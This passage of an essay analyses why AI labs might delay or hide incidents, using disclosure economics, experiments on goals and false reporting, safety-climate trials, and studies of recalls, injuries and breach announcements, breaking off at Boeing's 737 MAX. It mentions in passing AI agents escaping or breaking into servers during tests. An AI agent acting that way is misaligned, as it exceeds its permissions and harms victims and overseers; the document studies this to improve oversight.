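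A coming share sale makes today's valuation matter more, though it doesn't make disclosure more expensive. Models like Dye's assume that managers care only about the current price, which is closest to true just before a company sells shares. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* models companies about to go public. Disclosure helps them by reassuring investors who fear that others know more, but withholding bad news can get them a higher price. An AI lab in the middle of a funding round faces a similar choice.

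### When concealment may come out

Hiding an incident is riskier if a victim or a journalist may expose it. Suppose outsiders would value a lab at 35 points if it disclosed an incident and 41 if it stayed silent, and being caught would leave the lab 20 points worse off than disclosing. Silence gains the lab 6 points if it works and loses 20 if it fails, so the lab should disclose if the chance of exposure exceeds 6/26, or 23%. If the incident is so bad that disclosure would leave the lab valued at only 5, successful silence gains 36 points, and the lab should disclose only if the chance exceeds 36/56, or 64%. A fixed penalty is therefore least effective at getting labs to disclose their worst incidents.

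A penalty that grows with what the company hid can still fail to deter concealment. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2015, working paper) studies a seller who has to pay damages if an investigator discovers the concealment. The damages are a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. If the investigator succeeds half the time and the damages equal the overpayment, the seller expects to lose only half of what concealment brings in, and so still profits from hiding the information.

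Higher damages can even reduce disclosure. Buyers know they may receive compensation, so they pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. With those numbers, the threshold in the earlier example with p = 0.5 rises from 41 to about 45. The effect reverses once the chance of discovery times the multiple exceeds one. It also depends on the damages going to the buyer, as they might when investors sue over shares. A fine paid to the state, or compensation to the owner of a server that an agent broke into, wouldn't raise the price buyers pay when the seller says nothing.

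Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 estimate that they do so more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they disclose too late. Leadership could matter, because a chief executive who expects to need the public's trust for years has less reason to hide bad news to protect the company's current valuation.

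### The incentive not to look

A legal duty to disclose removes the choice to hide known incidents, but it also gives a company a reason not to look for others. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

The earlier example shows why. With p = 0.5 and no duty to disclose, outsiders value a company that doesn't look at 41, because they can't tell it from one hiding bad news. A company that looks can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, which gives it an average value of about 59, so looking gains it 17 points. If a duty requires every informed company to disclose, outsiders know that a silent company hasn't looked, and value it at 50. A company that looks must publish whatever it finds, so its value also averages 50. Looking then gains it nothing, and even a small cost is enough to deter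 it from looking.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, doesn't regard this as an argument against the duty. In his model, sellers who may keep silent investigate too much, because part of their gain is only a better price at the buyer's expense. A duty to disclose corrects this, and he concludes that imposing it on sellers is socially desirable. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty no longer produces the ideal outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate, which is surely true of labs.

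Shavell also separates information that only predicts a value from information that can raise it. A lab that reads its logs can stop an agent or warn a victim, so its investigations mostly produce the second kind. Under a duty to disclose, the lab would still investigate when the repair was worth more to it than the cost of the search, but it would investigate too little when most of the benefit went to outsiders. A duty to disclose AI incidents therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, especially if the legal deadline starts only when the lab becomes aware of the incident.

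### What a disclosure does to rivals

Bad news from one lab can help or hurt the others, depending on the cause. If an agent escaped because a lab had misconfigured its own network, customers have a reason to switch to a rival, so the lab that admits this loses some value and strengthens its competitors. If the agent escaped because all current models tend to behave that way, customers would be no safer with a rival.

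In the models Smith reviews, companies are reluctant to publish good news that would also encourage their competitors. It follows that they should be more willing to publish bad news if it would also discourage competitors. But a shared danger can give a whole industry a reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. If the maker of the least harmful cigarette had disclosed its risks, smokers would have become afraid of all cigarettes.

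A lab that publishes a detailed account of how an agent escaped also helps its rivals, who can fix the same weakness without paying the lab for the information. Each lab therefore has too little reason to share what it has learned.

When several labs share a problem, one lab's disclosure can prompt others to disclose, because it changes how outsiders interpret their silence. Suppose several labs use the same testing arrangement and one reports that it failed. Outsiders now think it more likely that the others have found the same failure. If their estimate of *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of silence falls from 41 to 24, and a second lab with news worth 30 will want to disclose too. The first lab gains if exposure was likely anyway, if its own case is milder than outsiders would otherwise have imagined, or if customers reward candour. Otherwise, it has harmed itself by informing the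 public about its rivals.

Most labs may therefore prefer to disclose second. In one result from Dranove and Jin's survey, when two competitors disclose in turn, the first reveals less than it would if both had to decide at the same time.

Companies also have reason to wait because they can disclose later but can't take back a disclosure. Smith points to work showing that waiting is valuable when outside information is about to arrive, since the company can stay silent if the information is mild and correct it if it is alarming. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests that investors can tell managers were withholding information when the managers respond to independently discovered bad news by revealing that the truth is less bad. A lab that published a reassuring account the day after a newspaper story would invite the same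 conclusion, unless it had learned the facts only by investigating the story.

Outside reporting can thus lead companies to disclose more than the reporters found. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) likewise shows that public information can increase voluntary disclosure, contrary to the common intuition that public information replaces it.

### Good reasons to wait

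A company that stays silent about an incident may have a good reason rather than a wish to protect its valuation. The clearest such reason is an unrepaired security weakness. If an AI agent has found a way into a widely used program, publishing the method before the program's maker has fixed the weakness would help criminals. That risk justifies withholding the method until the repair is available, but it seldom justifies hiding that an incident happened, and it is a reason to tell the maker sooner.

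A victim may also ask the lab to stay silent while the victim secures its systems and informs its customers. The lab should give that request weight because it caused the incident. But other companies with the same weakness need a warning, which the lab can often give without naming the victim. The lab also benefits from silence, so its claim to be respecting the victim's wishes is more convincing if the victim confirms it.

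Publicity can damage a police inquiry by alerting a suspect or prompting someone to destroy evidence. This is a strong reason for a lab to stay silent when people have used its model to commit a crime. It is a weaker reason when the lab's own agent broke into a server during a test, since there may be no outside suspect to alert. If the police are investigating the lab itself, its lawyers may advise silence to protect the lab from the consequences of disclosure rather than to benefit the public.

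Incomplete facts are the hardest reason for delay to judge. An early account may name the wrong cause or miss many of the victims, and many people who read it will never see the correction. But investigations have no natural end, so a lab can always find another log to check before it reports. A short first notice that separates what the lab knows from what it suspects would avoid most false statements without the delay of a complete report.

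Legitimate delays also make silence less suspicious, which helps companies that have no good reason for it. Suppose outsiders think a lab is informed with probability 0.9, and that a third of informed labs have good reasons not to speak yet. The chance that a lab is both informed and free to speak is then 0.6, and the threshold in Dye's model rises from 24 to 39. The effect is weaker if good reasons arise mainly with serious incidents, because outsiders would then think worse of silence. A lab can remove much of the effect by announcing that it has found an incident, why it is withholding the details, and the date on which it will publish them or explain a further delay.

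## What controlled experiments show

Controlled experiments measure what people actually do, whereas the economic models predict behavior by assuming that people respond consistently to rewards. Researchers decide at random who gets a target, a bonus or some advice, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the treatment or chance. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment from inside a frontier lab, so the evidence comes from students, factory workers and players of simple games.

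### Targets and false reports

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates one minute in each of seven rounds to make words from a set of seven letters. They told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words a round, which only about the top tenth of performances in a pilot study had reached. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

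The students then checked their words against a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine words or fewer than nine. They put their word lists and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes and had good reason to think nobody could match the two. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the experimenters pair the papers without learning anyone's name.

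| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who falsely claimed nine words at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

In both goal groups, students falsely claimed success clearly more often than they failed to claim a real success. In the do-your-best group, the two errors were about equally common. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because a careless student would also sometimes fail to claim a success.

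The students with a goal were more likely to make false claims even when no money depended on it. Adding the $2 raised the figures further, but that difference could easily be chance. The result for goals without money is also weaker than it looks, because Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests. If such a goal had no effect, a gap this large in the predicted direction would occur about 4% of the time. A two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, gives about 8%, above the usual limit of 5%. The evidence is much stronger when both goal groups are combined and compared with the do-your-best group.

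Even in the third group, most students never made a false claim. They could have taken all $14 unnoticed, but nobody took money without ticking the box that entitled them to it, except one student who kept an extra dollar. Some students who would not just take the money were willing to fill in the form wrongly, especially when the claim was nearly true. A comparable case in an AI lab might be a release that has passed all but one of its required checks on the day it is due.

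The goals produced no clear gain in output to offset this, since the differences in the number of valid words could be due to chance. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, which used a similar word game, also found that productivity was about the same whether participants were paid for hitting a target, for each word or for beating others. But Schweitzer and colleagues point out that one-minute rounds gave goals little chance to improve performance by making people persist, as they do in many other studies.

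There doesn't seem to be a direct replication, so the exact percentages come from one group of students. Welsh, Bush and colleagues later compared goals for results with goals for learning, in the laboratory and in the field, in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (2019). Learning goals led to less unethical behaviour without lowering performance, and the harm from result goals grew with their difficulty. An AI lab might apply this by asking a team to find out how a model fails rather than to clear it by Friday.

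These experiments measured how honestly people reported their finished work. They support the claim that rewards distort what staff report, but they don't show that people with targets do the work itself less carefully.

### Supervisors who talk about safety

The best evidence that leaders can change how much care people take comes from factories. Dov Zohar, a management researcher at the Technion in Israel, observed that working safely is slower and less comfortable, while the accident it prevents is unlikely on any given day. Workers therefore look to their supervisor to see whether speed or safety matters more. Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, used interviews with workers to give supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers.

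*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports that in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, the share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly and more workers wore earplugs. Nothing comparable happened in the 18 control groups. The supervisors' managers also saw the figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a priority, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of pressure from managers.

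Zohar and Luria tested the same idea in an oil refinery and two food plants. In the refining section, safety came up in about 35% of conversations before the feedback began and 70% four months after it ended, while unsafe behaviour fell from about 20% of observations to almost none. In a dairy plant, the share of conversations that mentioned safety rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but unsafe behaviour fell only to about 30% of observations.

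In the dairy plant, the hardest habit to change was propping doors open. The doors separated noise from traffic, but keeping them closed meant that a worker with a cart had to stop twice at each one. This fits the theory that care is hardest to maintain where it conflicts most directly with speed. However, Zohar and Luria describe no control groups for these three plants, and a new majority owner known for emphasizing safety had recently taken over one of the food plants, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

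Zohar and Polachek (2014) ran a stronger test in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. They randomly assigned the 26 supervisors of a metal manufacturer to receive feedback or no feedback. Assistants phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their last conversation. The 13 supervisors in the feedback group then saw their own team's answers as a bar chart, in two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, and chose their own goals for the following weeks. Two outside safety consultants inspected every team before and after, without knowing which group it was in.

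| | Feedback group, before → after | Control group, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |
| Workers' view of their supervisor's commitment to safety (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' own account of how safely they work (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |

The inspection scores matter most, because the workers knew about the project and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Those scores rose 1.9 points in the feedback group relative to the control group, more than one and a half times the typical spread between teams. That is a very large effect for about an hour and a half of each supervisor's time.

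One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped his team with one from the control group, which slightly weakens the randomisation. The paper also gives average ratings of about 0.8 for talk about teamwork on a scale described as starting at 1, so either the scale or the ratings must be misreported. Neither problem could easily produce the gap in inspection scores.

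The trial didn't measure injuries or production. Workers in the feedback group heard much less about speed and reported a lighter workload, so output may have fallen. Zohar and Luria state that production didn't suffer in their plants, but they report no production figures. These trials therefore show that leaders can get workers to take more care, but not how this affects production.

Independent evidence is still limited. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) lists eight earlier studies that tried to improve safety climate, three of which Zohar wrote or co-wrote. It says these studies mostly changed how supervisors deal with employees, which leaves open what other measures could achieve.

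### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The unraveling argument says that companies will disclose almost everything because outsiders assume the worst about silence, so it depends on outsiders reasoning this way. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with participants who earned cash. A sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver or keep quiet.

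Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Receivers should have inferred that silence meant bad news, but many weren't sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were exploiting a mistake that receivers did make.

Even a small amount of such trust can keep a lot of bad news hidden. Take the earlier example of companies with news scored from 0 to 100, where everyone knows that each company has news and disclosure is free. Suppose a quarter of outsiders value a silent company at the overall average of 50, while the rest correctly work out the average of the silent companies. A company with news *T* is then indifferent between speaking and silence when

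T = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × T/2,

which gives T = 20. The worst fifth of all news stays hidden, and if half of the outsiders are trusting, the worst third does.

People rarely get the kind of feedback that corrects this mistake when it comes to AI incidents. They learn what a lab's silence concealed only if someone exposes it, as Reuters did with one OpenAI incident in September 2026. They get no similar confirmation when a silent lab had nothing to report, so they could end up too suspicious as well as too trusting.

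A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes from this research that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. For AI, a regulator could regularly publish a list of which labs reported incidents, which declared they had none and which said nothing. Investors and specialist journalists may need less help than the players in the experiment, since interpreting companies' silence is part of their job.

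### A race between two players

Most research on AI races uses mathematical models and simulations. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports an experiment in which people played a race game. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

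Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. That chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds and then won or tied faced a 45% chance of a setback.

Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who disliked risk in a separate test played no more safely than the rest.

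The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so. The "falling behind" effect in the paper's title was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Judging by the published coefficients, a lead slightly raised the odds that players who had just chosen Unsafe would do so again. The title therefore describes some players' behaviour better than others', and a new experiment would have to confirm the effect.

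The design also limits what the experiment can show about competition, because every participant was in a race, with no solo developers for comparison. The finding that players copy each other's risks suggests that one careless lab could make others careless, but the researchers' advice to reduce competitive pressure goes beyond what they tested. They cite older contest experiments that provide more direct evidence. In those, people often took more risk when the winner took a larger share or when they had little chance of winning, though the results depended on the details.

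The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The stakes are higher in a lab with several thousand highly paid researchers than in these settings. The students could earn at most $14 for meeting their goals, while a researcher's shares may be worth a fortune. Higher stakes increase both the reward for a false report and the loss if it is discovered, so they could raise or lower the rate of false reports. The finding that a goal can tempt people to report falsely even when no bonus depends on it probably applies to labs too. If so, a lab that abolished launch bonuses but kept its launch dates would remove only part of the pressure.

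The experiments were also short. The word game took seven minutes, and the longest follow-up in the factories was four months. Zohar and Polachek planned another measurement after a year but had to cancel it when the company changed hands. At a lab, a habit of care would have to last through years of launches. But people who work together for years have more chances to discover a false report, and Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to do less harm where others can see the work.

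The results are even harder to transfer to AI labs because researchers and labs choose each other. Some researchers join because they worry about dangerous AI, and others because they want to build the strongest model first, so a lab's staff could be more or less careful than the average student. Researchers can also find another job more easily than most factory workers, which makes a supervisor's approval matter less to them but also makes objecting less risky.

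The kind of care matters too, because an inspector can see whether a worker is wearing earplugs much more easily than whether an engineer has thought hard about a strange log entry. Zohar and Polachek also removed from their inspection list every hazard that depended on senior management. Their trial therefore shows what a direct supervisor can change within limits set by senior management, but not the effect of a chief executive moving a launch date. None of these experiments tested whether leaders affect what a company tells the public.

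A lab could run the supervisor trial on itself with few resources, since two graduate students with about an hour of training led Zohar and Polachek's feedback sessions. It could randomly choose half of its team leads, ask their staff what had seemed important in their last conversation with their lead, and show those leads the answers. It could then plant harmless anomalies in every team's logs and count how many each team investigated and reported. Because the lab would know how many it had planted, it could attribute a rise in reports to better detection and reporting rather than to more incidents.

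## What studies of other industries found

Records from drug makers, factories, hospitals and an aircraft company cover high stakes and long periods that experiments can't reproduce. But nobody assigned these organisations their pay plans or managers at random, so a company that pays its chief executive differently probably differs in other ways too. The records can still count against a theory if they don't show a correlation it predicts. A correlation that does appear supports the theory better when the obvious rival explanations predict something else.

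### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option lets its owner buy a share later at a price set today. The owner profits if the share price rises and can choose not to buy if it falls. Executives with many options therefore gain when a risky decision succeeds and lose little when it fails.

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied whether such executives oversee more dangerous products. They followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011, according to *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015), a release from their university. They measured options as a share of each executive's pay over two years, then looked at product recalls in the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. The companies sold food, personal care products,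 drugs and medical devices, and the study counted only recalls of products that could harm health, according to *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015). A press report quoted in *Stock options* (Strategic CSR, 2016) says a recall becomes 35% more likely when options rise from 25% to 75% of pay. A 20% chance, for example, would become 27%.

Measuring pay before recalls makes it unlikely that the recalls caused the pay, but a third factor could still have caused both. For example, a board that plans many new products may grant more stock options to encourage bold decisions, and new products may fail more often whatever the executive earns.

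Recall counts also partly measure companies' willingness to announce recalls. The link with options was strongest for new executives, but *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2021) found that new executives announce more recalls anyway. Among 125 companies with 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016, recalls were 77% more common in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers suggest that new leaders can blame their predecessors, while established ones would have to take the blame themselves. The effect may be smaller at FDA-regulated companies, because consumer products are less tightly regulated.

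Newer research uses violations that regulators recorded, so the data doesn't depend on companies choosing to announce them. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024), in *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, studied 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. They measured how much a chief executive's wealth would grow if the company's share price became more volatile, which is a direct measure of the reward for taking risks. Companies where this reward was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between companies, had 6.7% more violations of workplace law. The average company had 0.406 violations a year, so this is about one extra violation per company every 37 years.

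They also used a 2005 change in accounting rules, which forced companies to count options as an expense and led many to grant fewer. Violations then fell, which suggests that the options had caused some of them. This inference holds only if the new rule affected violations solely through the chief executive's pay.

That assumption is questionable because the rule also made options for ordinary employees more expensive. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule change and found that options for ordinary staff lead to fewer injuries. It attributes this to employees staying longer and cooperating more, and the effect was larger where workers could easily change jobs. If cutting stock options for staff made workplaces more dangerous, the fall in violations would understate the benefit of changing the chief executive's pay.

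Together, the two results suggest that the effect of shares on safety depends on who holds them. A lab that gives shares to most of its staff may strengthen cooperation on safety but also make everyone keener to launch. The studies of injuries don't show which effect would be larger in a lab, where a careless launch may hurt strangers rather than the employee's own colleagues.

The conference paper *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* links paying managers for safety results to fewer injuries, and bonuses that depend strongly on performance to more injuries. Holmström and Milgrom's model of two competing tasks would predict this. However, managers who earn more when the injury count is low can lower it either by preventing injuries or by discouraging people from reporting them.

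### Earnings targets and injured workers

Financial analysts forecast the profits of publicly traded companies every quarter. A company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast by even a cent a share, so managers have a reason to cut costs or speed up work when profits are close to the forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this harms workers' health.

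Researchers linked injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, to the finances of the companies that owned each site. The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual sites between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The researchers compared companies that met the earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents, with those that missed it or beat it by more.

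The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in companies that only just met earnings expectations and 3.69 in the others. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 5% to 15%. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary, gives about 12%.

The main rival explanation is strong demand. A factory with too many orders may work overtime, make more money and injure more people, without any manager thinking about a forecast. But then companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, and they didn't. It is harder to rule out that managers who adjust profits to the cent also neglect safety all year. In that case, just meeting a forecast would be a sign of such managers, not a cause of the injuries.

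Caskey and Ozel looked for signs of how pressure to meet forecasts might lead to injuries. Among companies that only just met the forecast, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where employees produced more. A 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries, so faster work alone probably explains little of the gap. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers had to infer safety cuts from discretionary spending, a much broader category. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance costs more, and where companies depended on government contracts. Each of these gives managers more reason to avoid injuries or gives workers more power to object, which fits the theory that managers weigh safety against meeting the forecast.

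Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, similarly found that injuries rise with a company's debt and when its cash flow unexpectedly falls, and that they decline when cash flow unexpectedly improves. Companies may therefore take less care when they are short of money as well as when the reward for speed is large, although the economic models of AI races focus mostly on the reward.

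The best-supported finding in the opposite direction is that companies covered by more analysts had fewer workplace injuries. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, expected that more analysts might either increase the pressure on managers or watch them more closely. In 31,336 yearly records from individual sites, an increase in coverage from the 25th to the 75th percentile went with a drop in the injury rate equal to 16.4% of its average.

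Bradley and colleagues then studied companies that lost analysts because brokerage firms closed or merged, which had nothing to do with safety. Injury rates rose at the affected sites, to 33.2% above those at similar sites elsewhere. That difference is surprisingly large for a loss of financial analysts, but this method is better at isolating a cause than comparing companies that just met their forecasts. The published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reaches the same overall conclusion and adds that the link between analyst coverage and safety was stronger in companies with weak internal governance.

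These results don't contradict Caskey and Ozel, because the relationship between analyst coverage and injuries remained when Bradley and colleagues controlled for whether companies had narrowly met a forecast. Analysts can both set targets that tempt managers to cut corners and notice when injuries become expensive.

Attention from headquarters may also either help or hurt compliance. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which sites that executives could easily reach had fewer violations in normal times but more when the company was struggling to meet its forecast. This suggests that what leaders want when they visit matters more than how often they visit, though the researchers inferred visits from ease of travel.

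A privately held AI lab has no quarterly forecast to beat, but it also has fewer analysts watching it. Research on private equity buyouts, in which investors buy a listed company and take it off the stock market, suggests that removing the pressure to meet forecasts can improve safety. According to UCLA Anderson Review, these companies' safety records improved in the two years after the buyout. But the new owners usually plan to sell the company again and want to show buyers a clean record. A lab preparing to go public would have the same reason to take more care, or to record fewer incidents.

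### The hospitals where better teams recorded more errors

In a 1996 study, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found that well-led hospital units recorded more drug errors than other units, though she had expected them to make fewer. The study is a well-known reason not to judge how careful an organisation is by the number of errors it reports. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises it in detail.

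The study covered eight units, chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have done so. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Separately, Edmondson surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their managers and teams, and 159 of 289 people replied.

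Hospital units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the two rankings match exactly). The relationship was slightly stronger after adjusting for severity of illness, which could have affected the result because the best teams may get the sickest patients.

Edmondson proposed that people in the better-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. She could partly test this by looking at how investigators had discovered each error.

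| Type of event | Correlation with the manager's coaching |
|---|---|
| All detected errors | 0.74 |
| Errors known only because staff reported them | 0.79 |
| Errors that chart review also found | 0.31 (not statistically significant) |
| Harm from drugs that didn't involve an error | No relationship |

The relationship was strongest for errors that could be discovered only if someone spoke up. If good managers had caused more errors, the charts should also have shown more errors in their units. With only eight units, chance could easily produce a gap this wide between two correlations, so the table supports Edmondson's explanation but doesn't prove it.

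A colleague who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results also observed the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most open unit, the manager thought it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) adds that managers in open units often discussed their own mistakes with staff. It also reports Edmondson's view that such differences arise within small work groups, even in the same hospital. An AI lab's chief executive could therefore sincerely want to hear bad news while some of the lab's team leads punish people for reporting it.

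Edmondson acknowledged that her data couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected, and she didn't claim that the open units were safer. A high count could also mean poor care, and a larger study gives some support for this.

*The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units at ten hospitals, then counted the drug errors each unit reported over the next six months. Units where nurses habitually discussed errors and questioned assumptions reported fewer errors, especially where nurses also trusted their manager. Units that reported more errors also received worse safety ratings from their own managers, which is hard to explain if more reporting is simply a sign of a good safety culture.

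Yet trust on its own was associated with more reported errors. By Vogus and Sutcliffe's coefficients, a unit one standard deviation higher in trust reported about 16% more errors, while a unit one standard deviation higher in safety habits reported about 11% fewer. Trust may make people report a larger share of their errors, and good habits may reduce the number they make. Vogus and Sutcliffe couldn't check this because they counted only the errors staff reported. They cite earlier work suggesting that such systems caught only 5% to 15% of drug errors.

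*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the injuries that 38 construction contractors had recorded for OSHA with medical records of injuries among the same workforces. Contractors whose employees rated the safety climate as poor had failed to record 81% of the injuries they should have, compared with 47% for those with a good climate. If one contractor of each type had 100 such injuries, the one with the poor climate would record 19 and the other 53, so the one with the poor climate would look nearly three times as safe. The contractors all worked on one large site, and other industries may record injuries more completely.

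Caskey and Ozel's injury rates came from employers' own logs, so if companies under pressure hide more injuries, the true gap is wider than 12%.

At AI labs, the closest equivalent to a patient's chart or a doctor's record of an injury is the log of what an agent did, but it is less independent because the lab itself keeps it. An outside evaluator with access to a sample of those logs could compare what it finds with what staff reported, as Edmondson's investigators did.

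### Owners who wait

Recalls are a good way to study delay because the FDA asks companies when they first knew of a defect. Medical companies start a recall about 90 days after that date on average, according to Mayo and colleagues. The consumer products regulator doesn't collect the date, which the researchers argue makes it easier for companies to delay.

*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,144 recalls at 50 medical device companies between 2002 and 2015. Companies were slower to recall products when their chief executives owned a larger share of the stock, especially if the defect was severe. One of the researchers said that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares the executive owned was associated with a 26-day delay (Ciciora, 2023, *Health Innovation Professor's Research Finds CEO Stock Ownership Affects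 Medical Device Recall*).

Delay seems to have cost these owners money, since waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in the share price after a recall. But the sample leaves out executives who kept quiet about a defect and never had to recall the product, so silence may benefit them more often than these figures suggest. Severe defects may also take longer to investigate, though that wouldn't explain why executives with larger stakes take longer over them.

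This result complicates a common proposal to pay executives in shares rather than options. After finding the link between options and recalls, Adam Wowak suggested that shares might give executives a better balance of risks, because shareholders lose money when a gamble fails. Shares could make executives more careful about defects, but if Darby and colleagues are right, shares could also make them slower to announce any defects that remain.

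Wowak and colleagues found that stock options had little or no effect on founders, perhaps because founders want to protect what they built. Founders still lead several frontier labs, where that motive could reduce recklessness and also increase secrecy.

The makeup of a company's board may also affect how quickly it announces recalls. The University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* describes a study of 4,271 recalls at 92 companies. Companies with at least one woman on the board announced severe recalls 28 days (35%) sooner than those with all-male boards. The difference may be due to the women themselves or to other features of companies that appoint them.

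Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more closely than faulty devices do, because outsiders usually can't see them. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell about 0.7% in the month a company voluntarily disclosed an attack and about 3.6% in the month an outsider revealed a withheld one. They conclude that companies disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones, as Dye's model predicts. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one occurred.

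Part of the 3.6% may be a penalty for concealment, since investors who catch a company hiding one attack may suspect others. In that case, the share prices overstate how much worse the withheld attacks were. The study also leaves out attacks that nobody exposed.

A company that has to disclose an incident may still choose a day when fewer people will notice. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, found that American companies tended to announce data breaches on days when they could expect other events to dominate the news. An AI lab could do the same while meeting every legal deadline, and counting the days until disclosure would not reveal it. A single announcement on a busy news day is weak evidence of this practice, because some will fall on such days by chance.

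### Boeing's 737 MAX

Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX show in unusual detail how commercial pressure, staff silence and late notification can occur together. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model. Its engineers added software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

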